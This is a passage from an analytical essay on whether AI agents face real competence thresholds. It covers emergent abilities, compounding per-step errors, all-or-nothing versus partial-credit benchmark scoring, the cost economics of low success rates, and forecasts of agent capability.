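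However, taking the maximum brings back part of the all-or-nothing effect, because it ignores every token except the worst one. Suppose a task requires 40-digit answers, and each training run has a 2% chance of failing to learn any given digit position. If these failures are independent, 45% of runs learn every position, 36% miss one, 14% miss two and 5% miss more. An average over tokens would separate these runs by how many positions they miss, but the maximum groups together all runs that miss any, so the runs seem to divide into 45% good and 55% bad (author's arithmetic).

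Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because errors are rare and an average would hide them. That makes sense if one wrong digit ruins the sum, but researchers usually require an exact match for that same reason.

Their other experiments give stronger evidence, because similar splits appeared in ordinary loss. In one, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near zero because they did not answer in a valid format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The models' losses on MMLU also fell into separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single peak in their distribution. The distribution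 of general training loss had only one peak. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently from the same mixture.

The failed models resemble an agent that cannot write a valid payment request, whatever its other abilities. But a run could count as a success here if the model only guessed in the right format. Resetting part of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for training one from scratch.

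### Competition for a model's capacity

Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for limited capacity in small models, and that chance influences which skills a model learns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of competition directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, which contained facts such as birth dates and employers. Biographies made up 10–40% of the data. Below a certain size, the models recalled almost none of the facts, but above it their accuracy quickly rose past 60%. The threshold was higher when the share of biographies was smaller.

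Changing the mixture had a similar effect on models of a fixed size. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of biographies recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, and 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training did not remove the threshold. In one run at a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts.

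Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that uses its limited capacity wherever it reduces the overall loss most. As a simplified example, suppose a model has already used M units of capacity on web text. Using one more unit for web text reduces the loss by 100/M, while using it for biographies reduces the loss by 1. Storing all the biographies takes 100 units. A model with up to 100 units of capacity will store no biographies, while one with 200 units will store them all. Recall rises from zero to 100% within one doubling of capacity, even though the overall loss falls smoothly. If biographies were half as common and therefore half as valuable, the rise would start at 200 units (author's arithmetic).

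Gu and colleagues report that the transitions also appear in validation loss, the prediction error on text the model did not train on. They found similar transitions when the added data taught models to calculate the slope of a line. The critical share of biographies followed a power law in model size, so these transitions were predictable, unlike emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them.

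The weakest point is that these mixtures are far from ordinary training data. Biographies made up at least a tenth of the data in the main experiments, whereas Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2, a recent family of open models. Gu and colleagues also found the same power law for facts from Wikipedia, but recalling facts is very different from carrying out a task.

According to the survey, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp rise with model size on any of the twelve. This suggests that jumps in individual skills rarely dominate overall benchmark scores, but it does not rule them out. The combined curve can be gradual even when each model learns each skill abruptly, if the models differ in their data and seeds or the benchmark tests many skills with different thresholds.

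### Evidence from inside the model

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. They use the definition of emergence from complexity science, which does not require a sudden change. By that definition, a system has emergent properties when its parts become organised in a way that lets a much simpler description predict its behaviour. For example, fluid dynamics can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking each molecule.

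Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change of state, such as a phase transition
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones

They argue that behaviour alone is not enough evidence in the case of a language model, because training adjusts every part of the model towards a target behaviour. Researchers would also have to identify the internal mechanism responsible.

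There is little evidence of this kind so far. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report that its output changed abruptly from fragments to coherent words early in training, although the loss curves showed no such transition. But they measured only the words it produced, not its internal workings.

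Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on double descent more persuasive. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the network's weights changed from exponential to scale-free at the peak. This connects a change in performance to a change in internal organisation, but they studied a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images, rather than a language model.

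Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that neural networks have genuinely emergent abilities because these come from the interaction of many simple units and belong to no single unit. Havlík thinks debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss this point. But the argument applies equally to a small network that recognises cats, so it gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular scale.

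The objection from complexity science is partly about what the word "emergence" should mean. An agent that never completes a booking is below a competence floor whether or not the missing ability would count as emergent. But if researchers could show that a model lacked the internal mechanism for a skill, they could predict that repeated attempts would not help and that the model would also fail other tasks requiring the skill. According to the survey, researchers have not looked for such mechanisms for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

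### Jumps in per-step reliability

The compounding argument assumes that p improves smoothly as models grow. If a model acquires a skill abruptly, p will jump on every step that requires that skill. The resulting competence floor would be real, and it would appear even on a one-step task.

A floor can also begin with a missing skill and continue because of compounding. Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve at a threshold and then climbed gradually. Suppose an agent acquires a skill this way, needs it at five steps of a task, and does every other step perfectly. At 40% reliability on each of those five steps, a test of the skill alone would show clear progress, but the agent would complete the task only 1% of the time. At 80% reliability it would succeed 33% of the time, and at 95% it would succeed 77% of the time (author's arithmetic).

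Differences between training runs could also produce the same numbers. Suppose a task needs five skills, and each model has an independent 80% chance of acquiring each one during training. About 33% of models will have all five. If the chance rises to 95%, about 77% will. The average success rate across models will look like the result of compounding per-step errors, even if models with all five skills never make a mistake.

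These experiments tested models on recall, arithmetic, grammar and exam questions, not as agents using tools over many steps. Zhao and colleagues used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues at most 6.9 billion, and Du and colleagues at most 32 billion.

Mittal's tool-use results for Llama models come closer to testing per-step reliability in agents. But the models with one and eight billion parameters come from different releases, and we cannot tell from them whether p jumped at some size in between or rose steadily.

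## Whether finishing the whole task is an arbitrary yardstick

Most agent benchmarks give 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about answer strings therefore seems to apply to agents too, with steps replacing tokens and the share of subgoals reached replacing edit distance. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 is a much closer answer than −9.34, but both get the same accuracy score.

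The article also reports two replies. Jason Wei argues that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, so the abilities are still unpredictable. The two replies defend different kinds of threshold, since Wei is arguing about what is worth measuring and Li about what can be predicted.

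### Four meanings of a real threshold

A threshold could be real because the model itself changes abruptly, lacking some mechanism at one size and having it at the next. The compounding argument does not support this claim, because it is based on the assumption that per-step reliability improves smoothly. Evidence for an abrupt change has to come from elsewhere, such as the training runs in which some models learned to add long numbers and others did not.

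A threshold can also mean a steep rise in success. Compounding does predict a steep rise when success is plotted against per-step reliability, though the same rise looks gradual when plotted against the logarithm of the per-step error rate.

Other people call a threshold real if nobody could have predicted it. A threshold caused by compounding alone is predictable, because anyone who knows how many steps a task needs, and how reliable the agent is at each, can calculate the success rate even when it is too low to observe. But those numbers are hard to find out in advance.

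Finally, there may be a success rate below which an agent has no practical use. Compounding determines how often the agent finishes, but not how useful a given success rate is. An agent could cross this threshold when its success rate rises gradually from 4% to 6%.

### Tasks that need every part right

A traveller gets nothing from an agent that searches for flights but doesn't book one. A half-migrated database can be worse than an untouched one, because its records are split between the old and new systems, and programs that rely on either may fail. For tasks like these, an all-or-nothing score describes the result accurately.

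The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a more general case in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many reported jumps in ability disappear under another metric, but he does not conclude that every emergent ability is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require several steps to go right in sequence, and a mistake in one can make all the later ones fail.

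Barak also argues that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not show which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't. For example, he and his colleagues had earlier trained networks to compute parities (whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are 1). The networks' error and loss dropped suddenly, while the weights on the relevant inputs changed more gradually. The researchers had to know which inputs were relevant to see this gradual progress.

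This is a good argument for steep and unpredictable rises, but it does not show that anything in the model changes abruptly. It also applies better to tasks whose steps someone can list beforehand, such as booking a flight, than to debugging or research, where much of the work is finding out what the steps are.

Some benchmark designers score agents the way Barak's argument suggests. *AutomationBench* (2026) checks only the final state of the business apps an agent has used and gives no partial credit. The paper adds that this keeps attention on side effects, which businesses care about.

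*Bank-World* (2026) gives partial credit for banking tasks, but an agent that fails a mandatory requirement gets zero. In one setting, OpenAI's Sol fully passed 55% of its attempts and had a mean score of 0.638, so its failed attempts averaged about 0.20 (author's arithmetic). Where some errors are unacceptable, even a score that allows partial credit depends mostly on whether the agent finishes the whole task.

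### Work that keeps some value

Plenty of work is still useful when unfinished. A person can add the missing table to a report or fix the last failing test in a program. Even a failed database migration does little harm if the software automatically reverses the changes.

The line between success and failure may also be the designer's choice. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 60% of the score. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted parts, and an agent independently gets each one right 70% of the time. It gets all ten right only 3% of the time, but at least six right 85% of the time. The lower pass mark moves the threshold and sharpens it. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per part by a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 20 when all ten parts must be right (author's arithmetic).

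Errors can compound in partial scores too, depending on how the score is calculated. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, calculates its partial score as the share of requirements the agent meets, but counts a requirement as failed if another one it depends on has failed. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent meets each with 70% reliability. Its average partial score is 23% if each requirement depends on the one before it and 70% if they are independent, although it completes 3% of tasks in both cases (author's arithmetic).

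### Both scores for the same agents

Three benchmarks report completion and partial credit for the same models. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in nine environments, including household tasks, games, websites and tools. Its progress rate is usually the largest share of a task's subgoals that the agent reached. Four people rated 60 runs on each of eight tasks, and their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. The progress rate therefore matches what people regard as progress, but it may not reflect how much that progress is worth.

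*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Half of the partial score is the share of points earned and the other half is a bonus for full completion, so an agent that earns four of eight points gets 25%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each.

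The table compares a strong and a weak model on each benchmark. The ratios and gaps are the author's arithmetic.

| Benchmark and score | Stronger model | Weaker model | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard, completion | GPT-4: 47.9% | Llama2-13b: 2.1% | 23 | 46 |
| AgentBoard, progress rate | GPT-4: 70.0% | Llama2-13b: 18.9% | 3.7 | 51 |
| TheAgentCompany, completion | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 30.3% | GPT-4o: 8.6% | 3.5 | 22 |
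| TheAgentCompany, partial score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39.3% | GPT-4o: 16.7% | 2.4 | 23 |
| OSWorld 2.0, completion | Claude Opus 4.8: 18.5% | Qwen 3.7-Plus: 2.8% | 6.6 | 16 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Claude Opus 4.8: 49.3% | Qwen 3.7-Plus: 21.5% | 2.3 | 28 |

Partial credit reduces the ratio between the two models' scores on all three benchmarks, but the difference in percentage points stays about the same or grows. The weak models can do some of the work, though their completion rates barely reflect it, and they remain far behind.

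Compounding could produce both AgentBoard gaps. Suppose every task is a chain of seven equally reliable subgoals, and progress stops at the first failure. Llama2-13b's completion rate then implies a reliability of 58% per subgoal and a progress rate of 19%. GPT-4's implies 90% and 67%. The same calculation comes within about three percentage points of the reported progress rate for 16 of the 19 models (author's arithmetic). The author chose seven to fit the data, and the real tasks vary a great deal, so this is only weak evidence for compounding.

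The two scores can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b made more progress on AgentBoard than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the 34b model often failed to issue the final "finish" command in tasks with tools, and they consider the progress rate fairer for this reason. A user waiting for the result might disagree, although a small change to the scaffold might fix this failure.

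*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that Claude Opus 4.7 is better than GPT-5.5 at turning partial progress into finished work. When models could make several tool calls per turn, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed 13.0% of tasks, while Opus completed 18.2%. None of the plotted models completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high. The agents could usually operate the software, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and skipped final checks.

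Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 18.5% completion and a 48.4% partial score for a new model built for computer use. Its partial score was slightly more than double that of Qwen 3.7-Plus, and its completion rate was more than six times as high.

### What a low success rate is worth

The practical floor depends on costs. Suppose a job costs H when a person does it. An agent's attempt costs a, and checking the result costs c. If the attempt fails, cleaning up costs d, and then a person does the job after all. With a success rate of s, the average total cost is

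a + c + (1 − s)(H + d).

Using the agent saves money if this is less than H, which requires

s > (a + c + d) / (H + d).

The table gives the break-even success rate for a job that costs $80 to do by hand. The costs are invented for illustration, and the calculations in the rest of this cost discussion are the author's.

| Cost of an attempt | Cost of checking | Clean-up after failure | Success rate needed |
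|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | 1.3% |
| $2 | $2 | $0 | 5% |
| $2 | $20 | $0 | 28% |
| $25 | $2 | $0 | 34% |
| $2 | $20 | $80 | 64% |

With the costs in the first row, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time is useful. One attempt saves only $3 on average, but the agent can keep trying until it passes the check. If its attempts are independent, it needs 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of $20 instead of $80. Repeated attempts don't help if the job needs a skill the agent lacks.

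An agent with a low success rate also needs a very accurate check on its results. Suppose the check accepts every correct result but also accepts 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, nearly half of the accepted results are wrong, compared with about 1% if it succeeds 80% of the time.

The floor is lower when people can use unfinished work. In the third row, if a failed attempt saves the person a fifth of the job, the required success rate falls from 28% to 9%. If it saves more than 28% of the job, there is no floor, because even an agent that never finishes is worth using.

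The success rates in the table differ by a factor of about 50. Under the compounding model, an agent that succeeds 1.3% of the time averages 4.4 errors per run, and one that succeeds 64% of the time averages 0.45. Their error rates therefore differ by slightly less than a factor of ten, or about one nine of per-step reliability. This means the economics of the job can move the floor about as far as the missing nine that Douglas described.

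The costs reported in *OSWorld 2.0* show that a weaker model can be closer to being worth using than a stronger one. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the benchmark's median task costs $80 to do by hand. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 in its best configuration costs about $72, so even if checking the result were free, the model would have to succeed about 90% of the time to break even. It succeeds 20.6% of the time. MiniMax M3 succeeds only 4.6% of the time, but an attempt costs about $2.40, so with free checking it would break even at 3%. It would save money if checking cost less than about $1.30 per attempt. That limit is probably too high, because agents on this benchmark succeed mainly on shorter tasks, which cost less to do by hand.

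### Forecasts from simpler scores

If completion rises unpredictably, scores on simpler tests should be a poor guide to agent success. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* tested this with ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The researchers condensed each model's results into three combined scores and used them to fit logistic curves for agent tasks. They left out the best-performing tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves accurately predicted the omitted models' results from models that scored more than 10 points lower. Programming ability had a large weight in both forecasts. However, the test was small, with only one or two omitted models per benchmark.

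The same researchers examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. Using models that were only slightly better than chance, they could often forecast where scores would start to rise. They later reported that their May 2024 forecasts held for models released by that September, including Llama 3.1 405B. Forecasts based on training compute alone were much worse, probably because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

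*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict the best agent scores about a year ahead. The method used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. In tests on past data from six benchmarks, none of them agent benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points, compared with 12 or 13 for predictions made directly from compute or release date. Some of the test periods were only two months long.

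Their forecasts for January 2026 were:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

A fair check of these forecasts has to use the right scaffold, because the scaffold can change the score by nearly as much as the gap between the two forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that spend more compute on reasoning. They expected agents to reach the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

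David Owen found that average performance on BIG-Bench was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. Forecasts of average performance are therefore of limited use to a company with one particular job in mind. The finding is also consistent with Barak's claim that people may not know in advance which new tasks a model will solve.

Forecasting success on long tasks from success on short ones depends heavily on how one measures length. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks usually take a person about two minutes. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 48 times as long, so if the risk of failure per minute of human work were constant, the success rate would be 0.02%. Measured in agent steps, the tasks are only about 11 times as long (318 steps with Opus 4.7, compared with about 30), and a constant risk per step would give 15%. Opus 4.8's best result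 on *OSWorld 2.0* was 20.6%. A Weibull curve based on human time would need a k of 0.56 to match that result, close to the 0.6 that Hamilton found on METR's tasks (author's arithmetic). The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because *OSWorld 2.0* also added kinds of difficulty that the older tasks rarely contained.
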